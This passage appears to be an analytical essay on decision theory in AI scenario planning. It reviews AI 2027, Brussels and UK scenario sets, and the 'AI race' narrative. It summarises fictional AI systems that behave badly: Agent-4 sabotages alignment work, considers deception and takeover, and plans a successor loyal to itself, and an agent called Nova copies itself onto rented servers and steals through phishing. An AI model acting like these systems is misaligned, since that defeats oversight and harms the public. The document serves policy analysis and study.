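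The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the disagreement with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If the rival's scores mirror ours, the racing table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since racing is better in each column but both sides get 70 if they pause and only 40 if they race. Suppose the players are psychological twins who think alike, know it, and have no contact with each other. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but doesn't cause the other to do so. Two AI companies whose managers trained at the same universities and read the same safety research might be a little like this. An evidential decision theorist could recommend pausing, 60 to 44, because of the resemblance alone, while a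 causal decision theorist would recommend racing.

Schwarz gives an argument for the causal side that is easily adapted to this case. Suppose our government has a spy in the rival's cabinet who knows what the rival has already decided, and suppose the rival won't find out what we do in time to change its mind. The spy will advise us to race whether she knows that the rival will race or knows that it will pause. We know her advice without hearing from her, so we may as well race. The evidential side can reply that players who cooperate with their twins usually end up better off than players who don't. The causal side answers that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without agreeing.

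A government can avoid the dispute if its rival can see what it does and respond. The pause is then both a cause of the rival's choice and evidence about it, so both schools can accept 60 to 44. The dispute matters when the two sides decide in secret at about the same time. It also matters when planners interpret history, because records of countries acting together don't show whether either influenced the other. The causal reading is safer for testing policies, because a government that pauses only because countries tend to pause together may have a rival that doesn't pause.

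Planners can rebuild the table so that its columns don't depend on its rows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms separated the factors an act may influence from those it may not, and used the second group as states. David Lewis's states are dependency hypotheses, complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what the agent does now. For example, the government might think there is a 10% chance that the rival will pause regardless, a 70% chance that it will copy the government's choice, and a 20% chance that it will race regardless. These figures give the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.1, and the same scores, 60 and 44. But racing no longer dominates, because pausing scores 70 and racing 40 against a rival that copies the government. The rival's three possible behaviors are response rules, which planners can use as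 a scenario axis.

### Predicting one's own decision

One objection is that the decision really is uncertain. A president may not know whether the country will pause, because the cabinet is split and the polls keep moving. If people betting on the result from outside the government can put the chance at 20%, it seems odd to forbid the president to do the same.

Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who says he is going to gamble away a windfall. You suggest better uses for the money. He agrees they are better but says you have missed the point, since he is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks that even if the friend's evidence is excellent, something is wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about something he has to decide.

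Some philosophers go further and hold that deliberation crowds out prediction. In the strong version of this thesis, a person choosing between options shouldn't assign them any probabilities. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz names Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi as its main defenders and examines their arguments.

Spohn's simpler argument is that the probability of an act plays no role in choosing it. A decision-maker "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". The first AI example supports this. The officials needed the probabilities for alignment difficulty to calculate 70 and 55, but they had no use for the probability of their own pause until they computed the misleading 58.

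Levi's argument uses bets. If a person thinks an event has a probability of 0.5, they should pay at most 5 points for a ticket worth 10 points if it happens. If the government is offered a ticket worth 10 points if it pauses, it should be willing to pay any price up to 10, because it already prefers pausing and can make sure it wins. If betting odds measure probabilities, the government must then be certain that it will pause. But Levi also holds that a person can't be choosing among options that they are certain they won't take. Racing is therefore no longer an option, and because only the best option remains, a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by refusing to assign probabilities to the options a person is choosing among.

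Rabinowicz replies that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Someone who holds a ticket on their own pause has a new reason to pause, so the price they will pay doesn't reveal what they believed before the offer. He concludes that betting odds are a poor guide to belief in such cases, though the belief may still exist. He adds that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do either alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, a government that doubts whether it will pause shouldn't pay 10 points for the ticket.

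Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a government with this doubt is no longer choosing whether to pause, so it may predict whether it will pause as freely as anyone else. If pausing is under the government's control, then buying the ticket and pausing is a single option, and the government can be sure of carrying it out. Levi concedes that people could assign probabilities to their own options without contradicting themselves, but he argues that for purposes of deliberation these would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in the decision.

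Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). One of his objections, which Liu and Price quote at length in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), is that a missing probability for a choice would leave other events without probabilities too. In his example, Hájek is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't give a probability to his going, he can't give one to her worrying either. Another objection is that a person usually has better evidence about their own choice than onlookers do, so it would be strange if only the onlookers could give it a probability.

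In the racing example, suppose the president's advisers say that the rival will pause with probability 0.8 if we pause, 0.1 if we race, and 0.3 overall. A formula in one of Rabinowicz's notes uses these three figures to calculate the probability that we pause as (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.29. The advisers have therefore assigned a probability to the president's decision, perhaps without noticing. If they believe that the rival responds to us, they should report the two conditional figures and leave out the overall one. For any other forecast that depends on the decision, such as next year's tax revenue from AI companies, the president likewise needs one figure for racing and another for pausing.

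Liu and Price think that much of the argument is about words. They compare deliberation to revising a belief. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it and is still considering new evidence. A constable who reports that she is 75% sure is misleading people, although she may still have the old figure in mind. Whether that figure still counts as her degree of belief is partly a matter of definition. They also imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. If she changes the second question to whether he expects to order toast today, she is only repeating the first.

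James Joyce is usually counted among the critics of the thesis. In his model of decision-making, half-formed intentions are beliefs about what one will do, and those beliefs help to explain how the action comes about. Yet Liu and Price quote him as saying that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", which is also Levi's view.

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the thesis as a claim about which evidence it is rational to consider while deciding, whereas Hájek understands it as a claim about which probabilities a person can rationally have. The first claim matters more for scenario planning. Even if Hájek is right, Levi is wrong, and the president may privately believe that a pause has a 20% chance, the 20% isn't a reason for or against pausing. Averaging over it to get 58 still hides the difference between 55 and 70.

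Rabinowicz does find some uses for such probabilities. A busy person might spend less time on options they are unlikely to choose, especially if those options look unattractive at first. Applying this to governments is risky, because officials who think a pause unlikely may never study it properly, which would keep it unlikely. He also mentions the puzzle "Death in Damascus", in which a man learns that Death, who predicts people's movements very well, will be waiting for him in whichever city he goes to. The more he leans towards fleeing, the more reason he has to think Death is waiting at his destination, and so the more attractive staying becomes. His beliefs about what he will do keep changing what he wants to do. A government whose rival has good spies could be in a similar position if it wants to do whatever the rival isn't expecting.

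People who don't make the decision face none of these difficulties. An outside writer can recommend a pause and also say it probably won't happen, much as AI 2040 assigns probabilities to its own plan.

Levi limits these restrictions to the moment of choice. A person may predict their own later choices as they predict other people's, because their later choices aren't yet available to them. A president deciding on a pause this year may therefore assign probabilities to the ways the government might enforce it in three years.

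### A pause that would probably go badly

Predictions about one's own later conduct raise a hard question about what to recommend. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter posed it in a 1986 paper with the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to review a book. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will never write it, and that would be worse than letting someone else review the book. Should he accept?

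The philosopher Jennie Louise sets out the two standard answers. Possibilists judge an option by the best outcome it could have, so they say the professor ought to accept, because he could accept and then write. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge an option by the outcome that would actually follow, so they say he ought to decline.

A pause can have the same problem. In the first AI example, pausing scored 70 on average, but that assumed the government would carry it out properly. Suppose a badly run pause, with few inspectors and companies training models in secret, would score only 30. If the chance of a well-run pause is 0.25, ordering a pause scores 40 on average, less than the 55 for racing. Pausing is better only if that chance is above 0.625. A possibilist would recommend the pause at any of these odds, because the government could run it well.

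Weighing how likely the follow-through is differs a little from strict actualism, which relies on what would in fact happen. *Probabilism*, a 2023 paper, proposes a graded view of this kind to replace both positions. Such a view suits policy because nobody knows for certain how an agency will perform.

Actualism implies that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and then write, but he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter raise this awkward consequence themselves in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). They answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he does accept and write, that reason no longer holds, and it is no longer true that he ought to have declined.

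The reply is consistent, but it may seem too easy on the professor, since his own laziness becomes his reason for refusing. White's gambler could say something similar. A colleague who knows the professor's habits should probably tell him to decline, because the colleague can't write the review for him. But the professor can write it himself, so he would be making an excuse if he talked about his habits as though they belonged to someone else.

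For a pause, the answer therefore depends on who would be responsible for carrying it out badly. If the danger is that a later president will stop funding inspections, or that companies will cheat, those decisions belong to other people, and today's president should take the odds of failure into account. If the danger is that the president will lose interest after the announcement, an outside adviser can still use those odds, but the president would do better to keep working on the pause.

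A president who doesn't trust their own resolve can also look for other options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) makes clear that Jackson and Pargetter treat the choice of which options to compare as separate from how to judge them. "Announce a pause" and "announce a pause in a law that already funds the inspectors for ten years" are different acts, and the second secures the funding now, while the president is still willing. Suppose that including the funding lowers the score by 5 points, for money and lost flexibility, but raises the chance of a well-run pause from 0.25 to 0.9. The second option then scores 61, compared with 55 for racing and 40 for the announcement alone. The professor could similarly accept the invitation only with a punctual co-author.

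## How published AI scenario sets treat decisions

A president choosing between two ways of ordering a pause needs scenarios that describe everything except the order itself. Whether a published set can help depends on whom it was written for, how its scenarios differ, who determines each difference, and how its authors expect readers to use it.

An axis is a pure decision axis if each of its values is something somebody chooses, such as a vote or a treaty. An axis is external if its values aren't choices and the stated user can do little to change them. All other axes are mixed, usually because they combine people's choices with technical or economic results that nobody can simply choose.

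### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) tells a story about the arrival of superintelligence, with one beginning and two endings. It came out in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* names no particular user. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it is also meant to start a broad debate about where AI is heading and how to steer it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague claims are more likely to come true, but he thought working through a specific case was valuable even if that case was unlikely.

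The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. Its rivals, including a Chinese company called DeepCent, are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a system called Agent-1 is helping the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026, China starts to pool its researchers and computing power around DeepCent, which later obtains the stolen weights of Agent-2. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

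Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it intends to build a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Researchers notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

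In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to jointly manage OpenBrain. The researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

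The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at the committee's decision. In the Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the Slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. At least two of the ten members must therefore vote differently, although everything up to the vote is the same. *AI 2027* attributes the Slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the public anger and the fear in the White House both appear in the part of the story that the endings share.

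The choice between the Race and Slowdown endings is a pure decision axis, and it is unusually clear that a committee makes the decision. The committee decides only how one company uses one model, which is a narrower question than the names of the endings suggest. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps developing AI and reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the Race ending. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator in December 2027, but nothing comes of the talks. Two months later the US president picks a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose", which most people would call racing.

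The endings also differ in much more than the vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Who settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent-4** | Stays in use | Loses its shared memory, then is shut down | The committee, then OpenBrain's leaders |
| **Alignment researchers** | About ten with full access | Several dozen outsiders join, and later hundreds | OpenBrain |
| **Rival US companies** | No forced merger | Five give up their projects, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power | The president, with the companies' cooperation |
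| **Alignment work** | Quick fixes fail | A new training method works by January 2028 | Nobody can simply choose it |
| **Deal with China** | 2029, a sham arranged by misaligned AIs | 2028, negotiated by an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | Both governments, relying on their AIs |
| **Result** | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Humans survive, under a world government that the US effectively controls | Follows from the rest |

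The president makes a second large decision by merging the companies. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, which helps it make up for its slower start. OpenBrain might have lost its lead for good if the committee had voted to slow down without the merger.

The success of the alignment work matters even more. Both endings could take place in the same world, one where quick fixes fail and months of careful research succeed. In that case the vote would have caused most of the difference. But AI 2027 uses a different rule for each ending. The Race ending was written first and follows what seemed most plausible after the choice. The Slowdown ending was then written by working back from an outcome where humans stay in control to the events most likely to produce it.

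*AI 2027* says in a closing note that its Slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

The committee can vote to carry on or slow down, and alignment can succeed or fail either way, which makes four possible futures. *AI 2027* describes two of them, one in which the committee carries on and alignment fails, and one in which it slows down and alignment succeeds. A real committee member would also need the other two, in which OpenBrain carries on and the quick fixes work, or slows down and loses control of its AI anyway. Without them, the member can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes is due to the vote.

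The authors do not present either ending as a plan. They think slowing down was the better choice at the branch point, but they reject many of the later choices in both endings. (AI 2040, by contrast, starts from a plan its authors support.)

AI Futures Project's follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes a condition the committee can't control by putting two strong competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. A set of scenarios that varied this gap would test the committee's vote in a way that the original two endings don't. The follow-up isn't a clean comparison, however, because it also handles Agent-4 differently from the Slowdown ending.

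### Five futures from Brussels

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) follows the planning tradition more closely. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In the online edition, *The future of AI*, the Centre invites policymakers to stress-test their policies against the whole range of scenarios.

The five scenarios differ in whether AI that automates research makes capabilities grow quickly or progress levels off, and in whether a single dominant actor controls the most advanced AI or several actors compete. Özcan and colleagues placed the scenarios on a diagram of these two dimensions after producing them by a different procedure. Crossing the dimensions in an ordinary two-by-two matrix would have given only four scenarios. They acknowledge that the dimensions are "not precisely defined" and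 that the position of each scenario is approximate.

The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Neither of the two variables includes a government decision, but two of the names, Diplomacy and Arms Race, describe what governments do.

The methodology page from the Centre for Future Generations shows how those decisions entered the scenarios. The team began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each either true or false, which gives 512 possible combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten story outlines. It then revised the outlines with the help of 20 outside experts.

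The following table classifies the nine parameters from the point of view of an official at the European Union.

| Parameter | When it counts as true | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Useful agents** | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps | External |
| **Automated AI research** | AI could make the whole research process at least three times faster | External |
| **Guardrails** | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse | Mixed |
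| **Scalable alignment** | Someone knows a method that works even when humans can't judge the AI's output | Mixed |
| **Narrow US lead** | The top US developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one | Mixed |
| **Clear front-runner** | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | Mixed |
| **Powerful open models** | Anyone can get the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | Mixed |
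| **US–China rivalry** | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other | Decision |
| **Safety agreement** | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, agree to binding limits on powerful AI | Decision |

Some of these classifications are close calls. The open-model parameter, for example, is mixed because a company can choose to publish a model's weights, but thieves can also make them public. Scalable alignment is a technical problem, but policy may also affect it. In the Diplomacy scenario, the European Commission sets aside 35% of the computing power in its new AI centres for safety and security research. If that research can help to find an alignment method, European officials have some influence over when one is found.

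The definition of automated research, for example, separates a technical unknown from a company's decision to deploy the system. The parameter is true if AI *could* speed up research threefold, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

The safety agreement is harder for the official to use. It counts only if the EU joins, so the EU can block it but can't bring it about alone. The Centre for Future Generations also chose its parameters for their relevance to decisions, and it mentions reshaping international AI agreements as one such decision. For an official considering whether to support a treaty, the treaty is therefore both one of the options and one of the conditions for testing them.

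The team had also considered conditions further back in the chain of causes. One was a public backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut AI progress down completely. The team left this out of the nine because a backlash works mainly by making companies stop scaling up their models or by making a treaty more likely. It left out a widespread belief that AI is conscious for much the same reason. These omissions make sense in a brief description of the world, since a treaty restricts AI development whatever brought it about. But for officials deciding whether to seek a treaty, public mood would be a better axis, because they can influence it but it isn't the thing they are choosing.

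The team also ruled out any future in which the US and China race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a high enough security priority without it. This excludes 128 of the 512 combinations. In effect, it is a simple response rule under which neither government starts a full race until AI can speed up its own development. The assumption is debatable, since governments have raced for technologies on much weaker evidence, but it is explicit, so readers can find it and disagree.

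#### What separates the endings

The endings don't all divide in the same way. In Plateau, a company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the run yields only modest improvements, investors lose interest and AI settles into useful, everyday roles. If it succeeds, a rival soon publishes the weights of a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. The outcome depends on a technical result, which suits a scenario well, although the bad ending also requires the rival to decide to publish.

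In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The incident frightens governments into cooperating. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, though both keep developing them internally.

Both endings of Diplomacy start from this agreement. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, a solution to scheming follows six months later, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty. In Unstable Pause, alignment research lags behind. Newer systems no longer reason in readable text, and outside scientists can't study them because the agreement keeps them off the market. In 2031 the US president approves a limited pilot of FrontierAI's newest system, and China does the same within days.

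An official could learn more from this pair than from the two endings of *AI 2027*. The scenarios in this pair share the same agreement but differ in the success of alignment research, so the official can see how one policy fares under two conditions. The later decisions to sign a treaty or start a pilot are partly responses to those conditions.

Comparing Diplomacy with Arms Race is less informative because the scenarios differ in their background assumptions as well as in whether governments cooperate. Both start with the same growth rate for the largest training runs, 3.25 times a year, but Diplomacy also includes a public scare and progress on checking what other countries are doing. In Arms Race, nobody has a reliable way to check, and a proposed pause fails for that reason. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the governments in Arms Race could have had the results of Diplomacy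 just by choosing differently.

Arms Race ends in either war or an uneasy balance between rival blocs. The team first assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict, but added the second ending after experts suggested that countries might act more cautiously. Which ending occurs again depends largely on decisions, but also on the risk of accidents and misjudgements.

The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios. This avoids presenting a reader's own decision as a forecast, but it leaves officials to work out which differences between the scenarios they could bring about.

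### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) leaves out the decisions of its main audience, government departments. It calls this approach "policy off", meaning that no scenario includes any new policy from the UK government. The office wrote the scenarios, its first set on AI, in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and published them in April 2025.

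The first set had five axes: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Combining the two extremes of each axis gave 32 combinations. The team narrowed these to 13 by eliminating inconsistent ones, and experts voted for the final five.

Because the scenarios left out policy, and most of the experts thought government action was necessary for a good outcome, the team deliberately avoided any largely favourable scenario. It also admitted that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The scenarios are therefore poor forecasts of Britain, but that hardly matters when they are used to test policies.

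The GO-Science set also has no scenario with a high level of global cooperation. GO-Science rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis, and the five scores for global cooperation were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A department could use the set to test whether its policy would work in a hostile world, but not whether the policy would still be worth having if other governments were already working together.

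The replacement, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), fills this gap with a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which allies agree on safety standards. The report has six axes because the team separated the effect on jobs from the level of use. The scores are relative to the present, so even the lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than in 2026.

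The scenarios still leave out UK policy but include other governments' decisions. In the Take-Off scenario, the US controls the most advanced systems, China is close behind, and safety suffers in the resulting arms race. A British minister can treat that race as a condition to plan for, but the scenario would be much less useful to a US president, whose own decisions could influence the race.

Britain's own decisions are hard to remove completely from the scenarios. The adoption axis covers how widely people and organisations use AI, and in one scenario public opposition discourages its use in healthcare, education and criminal justice. The British state pays for most healthcare and schooling and runs the courts, so it decides much of this use itself. In Augmented Growth, officials might also wonder whether Britain is one of the allies that have agreed on standards. Before testing a policy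 on AI in hospitals or on an international agreement, a department would have to adjust these details so that the scenario didn't already assume the decision being tested.

By these standards, capability is the only external axis of the six. The British government can influence each of the others through public spending, employment law, security work or diplomacy, although none of them is simply a choice.

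### Jobs and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a two-by-two based on how fast AI advances and how well workers' skills keep up. The report draws on a group of chief strategy officers and other experts, and it discusses what the four futures mean for corporate strategy and investment. In the most favourable future, Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and most workers are ready to use it.

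A company can treat the speed of AI progress as external unless it is one of the few companies driving that progress. The skills axis is only partly external, because a company trains its own staff but has little effect on the national workforce. Managers who test a training programme against these futures should take "workforce readiness" to mean the skills of the people they could hire. Otherwise the programme's success is already built into half of the futures and its failure into the other half.

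Governments face a larger version of this problem. The World Economic Forum's summary, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), describes uncertainty for "businesses and policymakers alike". But a minister of education has far more say over a country's skills than any employer does, so a scenario with a poorly prepared workforce may partly describe the minister's own failure.

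*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) avoids such overlaps by using one main dimension. They wrote the paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. Its four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, and the OECD's AI capability indicators define the levels. Each scenario has possible variations.

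A ministry can use the scenarios as a simple baseline by writing down what AI will be able to do in 2030 under each one and checking how its plans for schools or tax offices would hold up. None of the scenarios is defined by whether governments race, pause or regulate.

This simplicity makes the axis less useful to more powerful users. AI progress might slow because the technology reaches its limits or because the US and China agree to slow it down. An education ministry may not care which, since its classrooms will have the same tools either way. A US president would care a great deal, because the agreement is the only one of the two that a president can work toward. That user would benefit from separate axes for what companies could build with a given amount of effort and how much effort governments allow.

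### Counting the axes

The table below shows how many axes each scenario set uses to distinguish its futures. Of the two British sets, it includes only the newer one, because that one replaced the 2023 version.

| Scenario set | Stated user | Claimed use | Decision | Mixed | External |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | None in particular | Forecasting and public debate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
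| Özcan and colleagues, two main variables | Policymakers | Testing policies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | UK government departments | Testing and developing policies | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| World Economic Forum | Business leaders and policymakers | Corporate strategy and investment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Policymakers | A baseline for analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **1** | **7** | **4** |

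Only one of the 12 axes is a pure decision. Replacing the two main variables of the Brussels scenarios with the nine parameters behind them gives 19 axes: three pure decisions, 11 mixed and five external. Separating mixed axes from external ones takes some judgement. For instance, someone who thinks the British government has no real effect on how AI changes the job market would classify that axis as external.

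These five sets were chosen for their variety and clearly stated axes, so the totals can't show how common decision axes are in AI scenarios generally. The sets do show that important decisions can be part of a scenario set without appearing on its main axes. A reader who looked only at the Brussels diagram would miss the treaty and the arms race, which are among the most consequential differences between its futures.

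Only one set has an axis that is purely a decision, in this case a vote. This suits its purpose, because it is the only set meant to predict and the only one without a named user.

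## Whether a decision axis hides who decides

The vote in *AI 2027* has ten voters and a count, so readers can hardly miss that people are making a choice. Labels such as "Arms Race", "Unstable Pause" or simply "race or pause" are much less clear about that. One charge against decision axes is that they turn choices into events, so readers stop asking who is responsible. The argument has three steps:

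1. A scenario axis presents its values as things that happen.
2. Readers treat what happens in a scenario as beyond control.
3. So when a choice appears as an axis, it loses its author.

Many labels do hide who decides, because they are usually nouns, and a noun needs no subject. Readers can't tell from "a slowdown" who would slow down, whereas "Congress limits training runs" includes the actor. Planners can fix this by changing the wording. The Brussels scenarios, for example, define their safety agreement by who has to join it, so readers of the definition know whose decision it is.

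The premise about readers fits people who learned the method from van der Heijden, for whom scenarios describe what is outside "our own" control. Other people may still control those things, and some scenario writers reject even the idea that scenarios describe what is outside their own control. The report on South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios, which Hughes quotes, told readers that the future "is not fixed but can be shaped by decisions and actions". The politicians, activists and business people who wrote those scenarios together would make some of those decisions themselves.

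The conclusion combines two different mistakes. A reader may forget that anybody decides, or may forget that they themselves decide. A president can make both mistakes about a national AI pause. A hospital manager planning staff numbers can make only the first, and it will not harm the staffing plan, though it might matter when the manager votes.

### Robinson's case against prediction

John Robinson, who worked on energy futures, made a similar complaint about forecasting in 1988. As Hughes summarises it, modellers who present forecasts as objective predictions obscure how much present political choices can change the outcome. Robinson wanted people who study the future to ask about "feasibility and choice" instead of likelihood, and he proposed backcasting, which starts from a future people want.

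Suppose a model projects that electricity demand will double, and a ministry builds enough power stations to meet it. Power is then plentiful and cheap, so people use more of it, and the forecast looks accurate. The ministry could have spent the money on insulating houses, but the forecast gave it no reason to consider that. Critics of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study based on a computer model of the world's resources, raised the related objection that it left out changes in politics and values, which one of them thought might be the most important changing part of the system.

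Robinson's argument applies less strongly to a scenario axis, because an axis has at least two ends and so shows readers that things could go differently, though it may not show them how. Hughes faults two-by-two matrices for setting world views side by side without showing how anyone could bring about or avoid the futures they lead to.

He also points out that Wack's team at Shell could be so confident about the coming oil shortage because they assumed that they knew the main actors' motives and that these would stay the same. Scenarios built this way help users protect themselves from events but suggest few ways to prevent them, which suited an oil company. If an AI scenario assumes that the US and China will always want to race, a president who reads it learns how to prepare for a race but not how to avert one.

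### The race as a self-fulfilling description

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

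By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was making a stronger claim, that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). One of his co-authors gives much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government hasn't tried to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need.

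The article also describes who benefits from the story. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. A self-interested claim can still be true, but these cases show how a company's plans can come to look like a national necessity.

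Even so, people who talk about a race don't usually think they are powerless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who was urging Congress to act and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The only choice the race framing rules out for him is whether to take part, so he still has plenty of choices about how to win.

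Believing that there is an AI race can cause one under some payoffs but not others. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a game in which two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A side that builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe, a side that built alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side's expected scores are as follows.

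| | The rival builds | The rival doesn't build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **We build** | −6 | −1 |
| **We don't build** | −10 | 0 |

The best move is to match the rival. If p is the probability that the rival builds, building scores −1 − 5p on average and not building scores −10p, so building is better when p is above 20%. If two governments each put the chance at 10%, neither would build and both would score 0. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuaded both that the chance was 30%, both would build and score −6, and each would conclude that it had been right about the other.

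In this way, describing a race could cause one. A diagram with "race" and "no race" at its two ends is particularly risky, because officials who read the ends as equally likely are setting p at 0.5, well above the threshold, even though they have received no evidence about the rival.

With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the best move depends on the rival only if the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is better whatever the rival does, so talk of a race doesn't change the best move. Above it, building is never better. Grace says her numbers are invented, so the exact limits mean little, but they help explain a disagreement about which game governments face. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents governments with a trust dilemma, in which expectations matter, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who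 thinks the risk is small will see a Prisoner's Dilemma and won't blame talk of a race.

There is little evidence that American talk affects Chinese behaviour. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is the kind of evidence needed, but it is only one remark. American warnings about losing to China go back to 2017, and by the critics' own account China still hadn't joined a race to superintelligence nearly nine years later, so if the warnings are self-fulfilling, they work slowly. The effect could still speed up, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China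 was starting to talk about superintelligence.

### Dismissing the slowdown

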